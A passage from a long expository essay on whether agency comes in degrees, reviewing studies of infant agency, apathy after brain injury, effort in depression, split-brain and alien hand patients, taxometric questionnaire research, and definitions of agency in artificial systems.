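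To find the moment of discovery, the researchers looked for the point at which each infant's rate of movement increased fastest. They found three patterns among infants whose activity rose by at least 150 per cent. The steepest increase came early in one group, whose movement rose by 281 per cent on average, midway in a second (175 per cent) and late in a third (151 per cent). The researchers interpret these patterns as different routes to discovering that "I can make things happen".

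This method can find a moment of discovery even if there was none, because any increase is steepest somewhere. For example, two simple programs might each kick ten times in the first minute and then kick more whenever the mobile moves. The faster learner doubles its rate each minute up to a limit of 40, so it kicks 10, 20, 40, 40, 40 and 40 times. The slower one increases its rate by a quarter each minute, so it kicks about 10, 12, 16, 20, 24 and 31 times. Neither program discovers anything, but the faster one has its steepest increase early and the slower one has it at the end. The earlier increase is also larger, as it was in the infants.

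Zaadnoordijk and colleagues raised this doubt earlier, in a 2018 study cited by Sloan and Kelso that used simulated infants, or "babybots", in the same task to ask whether infants' behaviour can reveal a sense of agency. The problem also affects attempts to replace the researchers' measure with a more powerful one. *Artificial intelligence detects awareness of functional relation with the environment* applies machine learning to the movements of three-month-olds in this task. This method could show more reliably that an infant's movements changed, but something other than awareness might still have changed them.

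### Was it a phase transition?

Sloan and colleagues describe the beginning of agency as a possible phase transition in the system of infant and mobile, in which the foot and the mobile go from being weakly correlated to moving closely together. The correlation between the connected foot and the mobile was 0.24 while the experimenter controlled the mobile and 0.73 with the ribbons attached.

Most of this increase in correlation could come from the equipment, since the sensor made the mobile move with the infant's foot. An infant who never noticed the connection would also show the increase. The researchers therefore need evidence of a sudden change in the infant, and they rely mainly on one boy, infant 104, for that evidence.

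When the ribbons were first attached, the infant moved for about three seconds at a time and froze whenever the mobile turned. After about a minute he became quieter, and about 95 seconds into the phase his rate of movement nearly doubled. His feet had begun to move less in step before this increase. After another short pause, he began kicking in short, hard bouts, each of which turned the mobile about twice.

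Theories of phase transitions usually predict that a system will fluctuate more as it approaches the threshold and take longer to recover from each disturbance. Infant 104's movements fluctuated more before the transition than after it, but the fluctuations shrank as he approached it. The researchers call the decrease unexpected and suggest that he was exploring less because he was becoming more certain of his control.

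The journal version reports that other infants did not all follow this pattern. Some fluctuated more before the transition, and others fluctuated more after it. The researchers interpret smaller fluctuations afterwards as better control and larger ones as exploration or play. Both interpretations may be right, but a theory that can explain either result does not firmly predict either one. The study therefore shows that some infants changed quickly and others slowly, which is not enough to establish a phase transition.

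Even a clear transition would not show that agreement between drives produces agency, because the system consisted of a foot and a mobile, and the experiment did not measure whether the infant's drives favoured the same action. The model behind the experiment also covers only the infant's movements and the mobile's. According to *Enactivism and Ecological Psychology*, it links the two through a system of equations and treats the sense of self as a collective effect of both.

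The infants did, however, have something like an internal conflict. Sloan and colleagues think that a drive to explore made them move, while the sight of the mobile turning made them freeze. Alternating between moving and freezing showed an infant that the mobile stopped when he did. If he had kicked without a break, he could not have ruled out that something else was turning it. Short bouts of movement and stillness were common across the group, with medians of 3.2 and 2.3 seconds. If this interpretation is right, the conflict helped the infants learn what they could do, and a single-minded infant might have learned it more slowly.

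Whether any of this is the beginning of agency depends on what agency requires. Sloan and Kelso define it as action towards an end, but they also write about an infant's realisation that he is a cause. An infant could kick to make the mobile turn without thinking about himself. Researchers disagree about which of these matters at this age, and a 2022 review by Bednarski and colleagues, which Sloan and colleagues cite, emphasises control. Fujihira and Taga (2023), in *Dynamical systems model of development of the action differentiation in early infancy*, hold that physical agency requires an infant to be able to differentiate its actions. They also note that spontaneous movements begin about seven and a half weeks into gestation, so if movement alone were enough, agency would start long before birth.

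An infant who discovers that he can move the mobile may already have been an agent in other ways, for example when he turned to feed. Likewise, an adult may suddenly work out which switch controls an unfamiliar lamp and then flick it several times. She has gained a new way of acting, but she was already an agent when she began looking for the switch.

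## Patients with too little drive and patients with divided control

Some brain injuries leave a person's muscles and intellect working but take away nearly everything he does of his own accord. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* describes a 60-year-old professor who used to start work at three in the morning. Within a few weeks he lost interest in his job, his garden and his food, and did things only because he ought to. During seven years of appointments he never began a conversation, though he gave short, sensible answers to the neurologist's questions. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about, he always said he had been thinking of nothing. He did not seem bored, anxious or sad. Scans showed tiny strokes in the caudate nucleus on both sides of his brain. The caudate nucleus is part of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the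 brain that help to start actions.

### Loss of self-activation

A few years earlier, the French neurologist Dominique Laplane, with Baulac and other colleagues, had described three similar patients in *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (1984). The patients had normal intellects and few or no problems of movement, but became active only when someone stimulated them. *Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) defines the syndrome as a failure to activate thought, feeling and behaviour spontaneously, which outside stimulation can completely reverse. Without that stimulation, patients typically feel that their minds are empty.

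The parents of one patient, a 19-year-old woman, left her on a bench in a Corsican village one morning to rest and found her in the same place after sunset. On another day she lay down under an umbrella on the beach, stayed there as the shade moved away, and was badly sunburnt. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes a man who dived into his pool, stopped swimming, and calmly realised at the bottom that he was drowning. When his daughter jumped in to save him, he pushed himself up to the surface.

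These stories show little sign of internal conflict. Nothing suggests that Mr. M strongly wanted to stay at the bottom of the pool. The measure of alignment from the student's evening doesn't explain these patients' inaction either. If none of a patient's drives is active, her alignment is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If she is hungry and no other drive opposes it, her alignment is perfect, but she still doesn't eat.

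Reports differ on which of these descriptions is right. A retired police officer with similar damage never asked for food, even after more than a day without eating, and ate dishes he used to dislike as readily as his favourites. His case looks like a missing drive, but according to *Scientific American*, patients do feel hunger and pain and fail to react. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes a related problem in people who often know what they want to do, and talk about their plans, but lack the drive to begin.

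These cases support the first reader on LessWrong, who held that someone can have little agency without being in conflict. The patients can still do almost anything when someone asks, but that ability doesn't seem to be enough for agency. When a man showers only because his wife tells him to, the goal seems to be hers. Mr. M's escape is less clear, because nobody told him to swim, and the sight of his daughter seems to have started him on a goal of his own.

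### Does the cost of effort win?

derefr could still reply that reluctance to make an effort is a drive, and that in these patients it wins.

*Disconnecting force from money* reports an experiment in which 13 patients with loss of self-activation and 13 unmedicated patients with Parkinson's disease squeezed a handgrip. In one task the experimenters told them how hard to squeeze, and in the other their force determined how much money they won. The two groups followed the instructions equally well. Their skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal, also responded similarly to the money. But the patients with loss of self-activation, unlike those with Parkinson's disease, did not adjust their grip to the amount they could win.

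If effort had merely deterred these patients more than usual, they should have squeezed less overall but still harder for a large sum than for a small one. It seems instead that the money affected them emotionally without affecting what they did. But if effort deterred them very strongly, the differences in grip could also have been too small to detect, especially with only 13 patients.

A task that requires almost no effort avoids this problem. In *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013) studied KD, a 41-year-old man who had suffered strokes on both sides of the basal ganglia. He had been outgoing, but after the strokes he spent most of the day at home waiting for his flatmates to come back and cook. He lost his job and did not get round to claiming unemployment benefit. After moving flat, he never set up his music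 system because he "couldn't be bothered". He was not depressed on any of three standard scales.

KD watched a light turn from red to amber to green and then had to look at a target. The reward shrank quickly after green. By the researchers' formula, an eye movement that started 63 milliseconds after green earned about 80 pence, and one that started after 280 milliseconds earned about 9. People need about 200 milliseconds to start an eye movement, so earning the larger sums meant preparing before the light changed and risking a 10-pence fine for moving too soon. Nineteen healthy volunteers moved early, either just before green or within 200 milliseconds of it, on 42 per cent of trials, compared with 8 per cent for KD.

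Effort is a poor explanation for this difference because moving one's eyes is so easy. Fear of the fine might explain it, but KD also ignored rewards in a simpler task that rewarded fast eye movements to one side only. Volunteers were 13 milliseconds faster towards the rewarded side, and KD was 1 millisecond faster.

An hour after KD took a single dose of levodopa, which raises dopamine levels, his early movements increased from 14 per cent in the first 100 trials to 43 per cent in the last. Six volunteers who repeated the task without the drug hardly changed. Longer treatment with another dopamine drug worked better, and KD became more motivated and sociable. Adam and colleagues conclude that insensitivity to reward may be an important part of apathy, though a single patient can't show how often this is the case.

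### Effort and depression

The first reader gave depression as an example, and conflict is more plausible there because depressed people often have painful thoughts that could compete with their plans. In *A computational approach to understanding effort-based decision-making in depression*, Valton, Mkrtchian and colleagues (2025) compared 41 people with depression, 46 who had recovered from it, 36 healthy people with a depressed parent, sibling or child, and 57 healthy people without one. None was taking medication.

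On each of 80 trials, participants saw a tree with 3, 6, 9 or 12 apples and a bar that showed how hard they would have to squeeze a handgrip to win them. They could accept or refuse each offer. The required force ranged from 20 to 80 per cent of each person's maximum, so the task was about equally hard for strong and weak people.

The 87 people with current or past depression accepted fewer offers than the 93 who had never had it. The difference was modest (Cohen's d = 0.38, where d is the gap between two averages in standard deviations). If the scores followed a bell curve, a random person from the never-depressed group would accept more offers than a random person from the other group about 61 per cent of the time. Everyone accepted at least 40 per cent of the offers, so there was no sharp division in the task between people who would make an effort and those who wouldn't.

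The most important comparison, between currently depressed and healthy people, is less convincing. Currently depressed people accepted significantly fewer offers than healthy people with a depressed relative (d = 0.41), but Valton and colleagues do not report a significant difference between them and healthy people without one. People who had recovered differed from the healthy relatives even more (d = 0.63). Reluctance to make an effort may therefore outlast a depressed mood, whether it helped to cause the illness or resulted from it.

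The researchers then compared 70 mathematical models of how people might reach these decisions. The best one combined a person's general readiness to accept any offer, her sensitivity to reward and her sensitivity to effort. To see how the model separates these, suppose a person's readiness is 2, the apples are worth 3 to her, and the effort counts against the offer by 1 for a light squeeze and by 4 for a hard one.

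| Person | Value of the light squeeze | Value of the hard squeeze |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 4 | 1 |
| Readiness lower by 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Effort costs twice as much | 3 | −3 |

Lower readiness to accept makes every offer less appealing by the same amount, while greater sensitivity to effort mainly affects the hard ones. Valton and colleagues found that the groups differed significantly only in their general readiness to accept. They had expected depressed people to be more sensitive to effort and less sensitive to reward.

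This is evidence against the simplest version of the reply, in which a depressed person refuses because each bit of effort weighs more heavily on her. But a defender could say that doing anything at all carries a fixed burden, and that depression increases it. Raising this burden by 1.5 has the same effect in the model as lowering readiness by 1.5, so no pattern of accepted and refused offers could distinguish the two explanations. So we still don't know whether inertia counts as a drive, even though we can now measure its effect.

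Valton and colleagues suggest that low readiness could instead come from low confidence in one's ability to succeed. The simplest version of this explanation fits their results badly. Someone who expects to succeed less often should respond less to the number of apples on the tree, but the groups were about equally sensitive to reward.

Other studies disagree about the cause. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes one in which depressed people were less sensitive to the size and probability of rewards, and another in which people who had recovered while taking antidepressants were more sensitive to effort. Tiredness may also play a part. *Fatigue Symptoms Influence Effort-Based Decision-Making in Major Depressive Disorder* (Steward, Culbreth and colleagues, 2026) links fatigue to choices about mental effort in a study of 18 depressed people and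 26 healthy ones. If fatigue is a drive to rest, some depressed people may be in conflict after all. The first reader needs only the weaker claim that low agency doesn't have to involve conflict, and the patients with brain damage support that claim better than the depressed ones do.

### Two halves of one brain

Other patients act readily, but two parts of the brain seem to control what they do. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres that connects the brain's two halves. Each half controls the opposite hand and receives what the person sees on the opposite side. In most people, the left half controls speech.

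In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) give a standard example. A patient sees the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. He says he saw "dog", but his left hand draws a fire. He never reports a hot dog, because neither half of his brain has both words.

Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the traditional picture in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017). They reported that patients with a completely severed corpus callosum could respond with either hand to things on either side. In their view, such a patient has divided perception but is still one conscious agent. In *Visual integration across fixation* (2023), Pinto, Villa and colleagues similarly hold that cutting the callosum splits automatic processes but leaves conscious ones unified.

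Two critics, Lukas Volz and Michael Gazzaniga, proposed that *cross-cueing* could explain the results. In cross-cueing, one half of the brain learns what the other half knows through cues from the person's body or surroundings. For example, a patient might hold a bunch of keys in his left hand, out of sight. The left half of his brain can't feel them, but it can hear them jingle, so he says "keys". He would pass the test even though the two halves had exchanged no information inside his skull.

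Cross-cueing makes it harder to tell how many agents there are. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs respond to each other's pushes and pulls but are still two people. The halves of a brain, however, share a body for life, and Korsgaard might say this gives them a practical reason to act as one. Both views allow for well-coordinated behaviour, so testing coordination can't show which is right.

Bekir and colleagues found no sign of the unity that Pinto reported. They tested three patients whose surgeons had cut the whole callosum (NR, TJ and LJ) and a fourth, BT, who still had about one centimetre of it at the back. In one test, an experimenter touched a finger of the blindfolded patient, who then had to indicate the same place on that hand or the matching place on the other.

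| Patient | Callosum | Correct on the same hand | Correct on the other hand | Difference in share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| NR | Fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0.50 |
| TJ | Fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 0.87 |
| LJ | Fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0.75 |

TJ said she felt nothing when the experimenters put an object in her left hand, although she could locate every touch when she answered with the same hand. When she tried to copy patterns with coloured blocks, she could not even arrange four blocks in a square with her right hand, and after some effort she said something was wrong with her vision. She then quickly made most of the patterns with her left hand.

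TJ's explanation was wrong but sincere, which is a problem for anyone who wants to learn about agency by asking people. But it doesn't show that she was two agents, because both of her hands were working on the same task, and the tests measured whether information reached both halves of her brain, not whether the halves had different goals.

### How few fibres are enough

BT passed all the tests. The researchers had expected him to pass only the visual ones, because the fibres at the back of the callosum mainly connect areas involved in vision. But he also named four of five objects in his left hand and followed spoken instructions perfectly with both hands.

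Brain scans reported in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, 2025) fit this behaviour. Activity in the two halves of BT's brain remained coordinated much as in healthy people, while a complete cut severely disrupted this coordination. All four patients still had other, smaller connections between the halves, so those connections alone can't explain why BT did better. Simulations in a 2025 Cognitive Neuroscience Society conference abstract also suggest that connections deeper in the brain are not enough to keep the halves coordinated.

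BT's case is good evidence against one graded view, that integration declines in proportion to the number of fibres cut. Bekir and colleagues suggest a threshold instead. Another patient, JKN, also kept part of the back of his callosum but failed some tests, and they think his remnant may have been too small. A sharp threshold is possible here because the callosum has a great many fibres, whereas the fox has only three drives.

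But the study compares only two amounts of callosum, none and about a centimetre. Integration might jump from 0 to 1 when three millimetres remain, or it might rise smoothly, to 0.5 at three millimetres and 0.95 at ten. Both curves fit BT and the other patients. To choose between them, researchers would need patients with remnants of several sizes and the same amount of time to recover.

BT took the tests about six years after his operation, whereas researchers had tested JKN probably within a year and another patient with a similar remnant within six months. Both of those patients had some trouble. BT may have had the same trouble at first, until his brain reorganised. People born without a callosum often show no such division, so a brain with enough time may be able to integrate its halves by another route.

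The tests may also make the contrast look sharper than it is. Where BT scored perfectly, a slight loss could have gone undetected. NR named three of five objects in his left hand, which counts as a failure because guessing would do at least that well about 6 per cent of the time. BT named four of five, which counts as a success. A single object therefore separated the divided patient from the unified one on this test, although the two men differed much more on touch.

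### A hand that opposes its owner

Patients with alien hand syndrome come closer to having divided goals. One of their hands does complicated things that look purposeful but that they did not intend. *Unraveling the mystery of alien hand syndrome* describes a 15-year-old girl whose left hand closed doors she was trying to open. *Good Prognosis of Mixed Alien Hand Syndrome by Verbal-Cue Rehabilitation Exercise* describes a 57-year-old woman whose hands came into conflict when she combed her hair or ate. Her right hand also gripped things, such as a comb, and could not let go.

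Frankfurt's unwilling addict gets the drug himself, but the girl never decides to close the door. In Korsgaard's terms, her hand is like a soldier who attacks without orders, so reaching out to open the door is her action, but closing it is not. Each movement can therefore be entirely hers or not hers at all, even if she loses control of her hand for only part of the day. *Intermittent Alien Hand Syndrome and Callosal Apraxia in Multiple Sclerosis* reports a case in which the loss of control came and went.

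It is less certain that the hand has a goal. Closing a door looks deliberate, but the brain's failure to suppress unwanted movements might also produce it. *Intermittent Alien Hand Syndrome* distinguishes a form in which the left hand opposes the right, usually after damage to the corpus callosum, from a form in which the hand grasps at things by reflex, usually after damage to the frontal lobes. It adds that researchers define the syndrome inconsistently and that damage in several places can cause it. We shouldn't assume that every patient with the syndrome has a second agent inside her, or that one explanation fits them all.

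The girl's scan also makes it harder to draw a conclusion from BT. Her callosum had wasted away, but some direct connections between the halves of her brain remained, and her hands still opposed each other. The surviving fibres may have been in the wrong place, or her illness may have damaged more than the callosum. Doctors can't control which parts of the brain a disease or stroke damages, so two patients with the same symptom rarely have the same injury.

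### Gradual and sudden changes

Patients can partly recover self-activation. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes LD, a 26-year-old kitchen worker who woke from a coma after a heroin overdose and did not start any activity by himself. Three years later he was choosing films, going shopping and dreaming again. Between the 15th and 36th months, his scores for emotional indifference and loss of drive improved by about 75 per cent, but he still needed help with anything that required planning.

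LD's partial recovery shows that states exist between complete inertia and normal activity. The researchers scored his drive only twice, so their results don't show whether he passed through these states smoothly. His readiness to act improved much more than his ability to plan, so a single scale of agency would misdescribe him. Levodopa, which helped KD within an hour, did nothing for LD, probably because the two men had different injuries.

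Readiness to act therefore looks like a matter of degree in LD and in the people who accepted or refused apples. The professor changed suddenly, from silence to answering normally, when someone asked him a question. This is not evidence of a threshold in him, because the question came from outside, like the fire alarm.

The callosum is a better candidate for a threshold. The patients with a complete cut were divided to different degrees, scoring from 0.50 to 0.87 on the touch test, while BT showed no division. But any threshold between them would be for sharing information between the halves of the brain. TJ would fall below it, yet she still worked at the blocks with each hand in turn.

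## What questionnaires show about degrees and types

Injuries that divide a person's control are rare, but questionnaires can compare thousands of people. They are suited to testing the first LessWrong reader's view that agency varies along an axis. If it does, people should spread out along a line rather than fall into two groups, as they should if agency is all-or-nothing. Psychologists have surveyed three things close to agency: conflict between a person's goals, how far her motives are her own, and breaks in her awareness or identity.

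### Conflict between strivings

In *Conflict among personal strivings*, Emmons and King (1988) asked 88 undergraduates to list 15 things they typically tried to do. The students rated how much these strivings conflicted with each other and how ambivalent they felt about each. For example, someone might want to keep her relationships equal but also to dominate people. The students also reported their moods and physical symptoms, in diaries or when the researchers prompted them.

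Students who reported more conflict or ambivalence tended to feel worse and have more symptoms. Saxena, in a bachelor's thesis, summarises another of Emmons and King's findings, that people spend more time thinking about conflicting goals and less time acting on them. This seems to support derefr, because it links inaction to conflict. But some of the effect could simply reflect limited time. If two strivings each need eight hours of a ten-hour day, a student can give them only five hours each on average, so the conflict makes her act less on each striving without making her act less overall.

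Gorges and Grund (2017) distinguish conflicts over limited resources, such as time and money, from conflicts between inherently incompatible goals. The student at her desk mostly had the first kind, and eating a sandwich removed part of it. Someone who wants to be both her friends' equal and their master has the second kind, and more time would not help her.

A single score for conflict can also hide its pattern. Fifteen strivings form 105 pairs. Suppose two students rate the conflict in each pair from 0 to 10. One gives 50 pairs a 1 and the other gives five pairs a 10, with 0 for the rest, so their totals are the same. The first has many minor conflicts, while the second may be unable to act on the things she cares about most. In the fox's case too, the pattern of disagreement among drives mattered more than the amount.

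The evidence that conflict does harm is mixed. Kelly, Mansell and Wood (2015), in *Goal conflict and well-being*, reviewed research on conflict, ambivalence and two related measures, and found the weakest evidence of harm for conflict between goals. The University of Exeter's *Goal conflict linked to psychological distress* describes a survey of more than 200 young adults in which those with more conflict or ambivalence had more symptoms of anxiety and depression, but neither predicted that symptoms would get worse over the next month. Low mood might therefore make people see their goals as conflicting, rather than the other way round. Gray and colleagues published a meta-analysis of goal conflict and well-being in 2017, but Gorges and Grund point out that the studies' designs are often too different to compare, so an average may describe few of them well.

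None of this research tests whether conflict comes in degrees. People answer the questionnaires by rating how much conflict they feel, so their answers would come in degrees even if the underlying state were all-or-nothing.

### How far a motive is one's own

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, grades motives by how far they come from the person herself. The student could have any of four motives for writing her essay:

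- *External* motivation comes from rewards and punishments. She writes because late essays lose marks.
- *Introjected* motivation comes from pressure she puts on herself. She would be ashamed to hand in nothing.
- *Identified* motivation comes from valuing the result. She wants to be a historian, and the essay will help.
- *Intrinsic* motivation comes from the activity. She finds the subject fascinating.

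According to the theory, these motives lie in this order on one continuum of autonomy. If so, part of our question has a graded answer, because agency requires goals that are the system's own.

Many researchers therefore combine a person's ratings into a single number, the relative autonomy index. A common version is

index = 2 × intrinsic + identified − introjected − 2 × external

Someone who rates all four motives at 7 out of 7 scores 0, and so does someone who rates them all at 1, even though the first person has every kind of reason to write and the second has almost none. Like the measure of alignment from the student's evening, the index ignores how strong the motives are, so we can't use it to predict how readily either person will start.

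Chemolli and Gagné (2014), in *Evidence against the continuum structure underlying motivation measures derived from self-determination theory*, argue against using the index at all. They applied Rasch analysis to two questionnaires, one about motivation at work and one about motivation in education. A Rasch model gives each person and each statement a position on the same line. For yes-or-no answers, the probability that a person agrees with a statement is

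P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's position and b is the statement's. A person one unit above the statement agrees with a probability of 0.73, and a person one unit below it with a probability of 0.27. The model works well for arithmetic tests, since anyone who can do long division can usually add. Chemolli and Gagné used a version of the model for graded answers and checked how reliably it ranked people. They found no support for a single continuum.

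Rasch analysis may be too strict a test of this theory, though. It assumes that agreement with a statement keeps rising, or keeps falling, along the continuum. If the theory is right, shame should motivate people in the middle most, because people at one end think only of the penalty and people at the other have better reasons to write. A real continuum with motives in the middle could therefore fail the test.

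Howard, Gagné and Bureau (2017), in *Testing a continuum structure of self-determined motivation*, reached the opposite conclusion from the correlations between motives in 486 samples with more than 205,000 participants. If the motives lie on a line, neighbours should correlate most strongly. Suppose intrinsic motivation has a correlation of 0.7 with identified motivation, 0.3 with introjected and −0.1 with external. If we treat 1 minus the correlation as a distance, the other three lie 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1 units away from it. All four lie on one line if the distances among those three also fit, for example if identified and introjected motivation are 0.4 apart. Howard and colleagues used multidimensional scaling, which finds the arrangement of points that best fits all the distances at once. The motives came out in the order the theory predicts.

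Marylène Gagné worked on both papers, and their results are easier to reconcile than they look. Rasch analysis is used to order people, while the correlations order motives. Motives can have an order even if a person has no single place in it, because one person can have several motives at once. A student, for example, can be fascinated by her subject and also afraid of losing marks.

Later work combines degrees and types. Litalien, Morin and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence of a continuum structure of academic self-determination*, used a model that splits each answer into a general level of self-determination and a part specific to one motive. With this model, they found evidence of a continuum among 547 undergraduates and 571 graduate students. Howard, Bureau and colleagues, in *Student Motivation and Associated Outcomes*, examined 344 samples and concluded that a motive's effects depend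 partly on how autonomous it is and partly on features specific to that motive. A single score for self-determination therefore loses information, even if the continuum is real.

Rejecting the single continuum wouldn't support the all-or-nothing view, because the alternative is several scales, and people can differ by degree on each. To find out whether there are two kinds of people, we need a method that can detect a category.

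### How to detect a hidden category

The psychologist Paul Meehl and his colleagues developed such methods, known as *taxometric analysis*. They use the word *taxon* for a real category, such as people with meningitis, as opposed to a group defined by a cutoff on a continuous scale, such as tall people.

Meningitis causes fever and a stiff neck. Among patients, those with the highest fever don't have the stiffest necks, and the two symptoms are also unrelated among healthy people. But they go together in a mixture of patients and healthy people, because most patients have both and most healthy people have neither. We can measure how far two scores rise and fall together by their covariance. If the symptoms are unrelated within each group, their covariance in the mixture is

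P × (1 − P) × (difference in average fever) × (difference in average stiffness)

where P is the share of people with meningitis. Suppose patients are on average 2.5 degrees hotter and 7 points stiffer. We can now sort everyone by a third symptom, such as headache, and calculate the covariance separately at each level of headache.

| Share with meningitis | Covariance of fever and stiffness |
|---|---|
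| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 4.4 |
| 90% | 1.6 |
| 100% | 0 |

The covariance peaks where the groups are equally mixed. If the symptoms instead reflected a smooth scale of illness, the covariance would stay about the same at every level of headache. A peak is therefore a sign of a category rather than a scale, and researchers can look for it without knowing who has the disease.

### A dissociative type

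Dissociation is a break in the usual connections between a person's awareness, memory and identity. It matters here because some people with severe dissociation seem to have several personalities, each with its own aims. In 1889 the French psychologist Pierre Janet treated it as something healthy people rarely experience, but William James and Morton Prince thought everyone dissociates to some degree.

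Waller, Putnam and Carlson (1996), in *Types of Dissociation and Dissociative Types*, tested this on 228 patients with multiple personality disorder and 228 people from the general population. Everyone had filled in a 28-item questionnaire about how often they had certain experiences, which ranged from ordinary ones, such as getting absorbed in a film, to stranger ones, such as finding oneself somewhere without knowing how one got there.

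Waller judged 216 graphs by eye to see which questionnaire items indicated a category. Absorption appeared to be a matter of degree. Eight other items indicated a category, including items about lost memories, feeling that one's body belongs to someone else, and acting so differently in two situations that one feels almost like two people. The typical score on these eight items was 0.7 out of 100 in the general population and 41.6 among the patients. The researchers also estimated each person's probability of belonging to the category, and most estimates were close to 0 or 1.

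So Janet and James may both have been right, about different experiences. But the category didn't match the diagnosis. The three methods put between 33 and 37 per cent of the sample in it, which is at most 169 people, so at least 59 of the 228 patients were outside it. Waller and colleagues suggest that some of the patients were misdiagnosed.

Later studies raised doubts about the category. The psychologist David Watson reported in 2003 that many undergraduates who belonged to it no longer did two months later. In *Testing the dissociative taxon*, Modestin and Erni (2004) studied 276 students and 204 psychiatric inpatients and found that membership did not predict who had a dissociative disorder. Watson's result fits poorly with the idea of a lasting type of person and fits better with the idea that dissociation is a state people enter and leave. But the questionnaire may also just misclassify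 people near the boundary.

The sample is another concern, because Waller and colleagues combined very disturbed patients with mostly healthy people. If we measured 228 jockeys and 228 basketball players, we would similarly find two clusters of heights, although height is a smooth scale. Waller and colleagues' estimates were well below the 50 per cent they had built into the sample, which counts somewhat in their favour.

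### Most differences are matters of degree

In *Dimensions over categories* (2020), Haslam, McGrath and colleagues reviewed four decades of taxometric research. Older studies relied on researchers' judgement of graphs. Newer ones simulate two sets of data, one with a category and one without, and calculate which set the real graph resembles more. On the resulting index, which runs from 0 to 1, values above 0.55 favour a category, values below 0.45 favour a scale, and anything between is ambiguous.

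Of the 185 findings without this index, 58 per cent favoured a category, compared with 17 per cent of the 317 findings with it. The index averaged 0.40. Simulations suggest that it has no significant bias for or against categories, so many of the older categories were probably spurious. Mental disorders were not significantly more likely than ordinary traits to form categories.

This casts doubt on the dissociative type but doesn't refute it. Haslam and colleagues grouped dissociation with suicide risk, self-injury and dementia, and the seven newer findings in this group had an average index of 0.504, which is almost completely ambiguous. Dissociation isn't among the six psychological categories they consider plausible.

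The evidence favours a scale much more than categories. None of the 52 newer findings about normal personality favoured a category. These findings concern traits in general, but if readiness to act is a trait like the others, we should expect it to vary by degree. On average, the index for mood disorders, including depression, also favoured a scale.

The six plausible categories are alcohol dependence, problem gambling, intermittent explosive disorder (repeated outbursts of anger), autism, suicide risk and paedophilia. The first three involve behaviour that people often fail to control. If one lapse makes the next more likely, as in Ainslie's model, we should expect a divide in such cases. Haslam and colleagues similarly speculate that some categories form as people learn particular habits. But the evidence is thin, since for most of the six only one further finding confirmed the original.

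Researchers still use these methods in other fields. *On the structure of psychoeducational constructs* (2025), for example, applies them to concepts from educational psychology.

### Differences between people and changes within one person

All these surveys rely on self-reports, and people can be sincerely wrong about themselves, as the jealous mother and TJ were. The paper on the University of Exeter survey suggests that ambivalence may sometimes reflect a conflict the person isn't aware of. A student who calls her motive "identified" may also have misjudged what moves her.

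Even accurate answers would show how people differ from each other, but little about how any one of them changes. Suppose that at every moment each person is either entirely behind what she is doing or entirely divided. If some people are divided for 10 per cent of the day, others for 11 per cent, and so on up to 90, a questionnaire about the past month will give a smooth spread of scores. The sudden switches of the hungry and thirsty mice likewise added up to a smooth average.

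People can also fall into distinct groups even when each person changes gradually. Adults divide fairly sharply into swimmers and non-swimmers because few are partway through learning at any given time, even though most swimmers learned gradually. Waller and colleagues inferred from their category that patients should recover all at once, when their personalities merge into one. They mention patients who did, but also others whose personalities merged in stages.

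Asking the same person many times would be a better test. *Individual differences in mixed emotions moderate the negative consequences of goal conflict* reports over 2,500 observations from 73 people, or about 34 each. The study found that how goal conflict affects a person's sense of purpose depends on how prone she is to mixed emotions. Such data could also show whether one person's ratings of conflict cluster at high and low values or spread evenly between them.

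## Measuring agency in artificial and simulated systems

Researchers can restart a simulated animal from the same state as often as they like and record everything inside it, so they don't have to rely on self-reports, as they do when they repeatedly question a person about her conflicts. They still have to decide what to look for, and some look for a set of conditions that a system either meets or fails.

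### Conditions for being an agent

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions:

- *Individuality*: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, without an observer to draw the boundary.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its environment.
- *Normativity*: the system regulates this activity by goals or norms.

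Requiring an agent to be an individual excludes more than one might expect. A table, a pen and a lamp form a workplace only because someone finds it useful to group them. The parts of a clock are physically connected, but which parts belong to the clock still depends on someone who wants to tell the time. Barandiaran and colleagues think that when people call robots agents, they usually rely on an observer to draw the boundary in the same way. If every agent needed such an observer, the observer, also an agent, would need another, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because it builds and maintains its own membrane.

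Interactional asymmetry is harder to define. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that the agent as a whole must drive itself, rather than be driven by "internal, sub-systemic modules". The agent doesn't have to supply the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with tiny wing movements. Nor is it enough for a movement to start inside the body, as the tremors of Parkinson's disease do. The condition is close to Korsgaard's requirement that an action come from the whole person, but it applies to cells as well. A hungry animal would fail it if hunger triggered eating the way a tap below the knee triggers a kick.

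On this definition, a system that fails any one condition is not an agent. The definition could still allow degrees, most naturally in the asymmetry condition, because the rest of an animal can have more or less influence on what its hunger makes it do.

### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, split normativity into having a goal and adapting to it, bringing the conditions for agency to four. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

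| Condition | What someone must choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Where the system ends | A stick may be part of the person who holds it or part of her surroundings |
| Source of action | Which causes to include | If we leave out the wrecking ball, a wall seems to knock itself down |
| Goal | Which goals are meaningful | A broken thermostat that always sets 20 degrees could have that as its goal |
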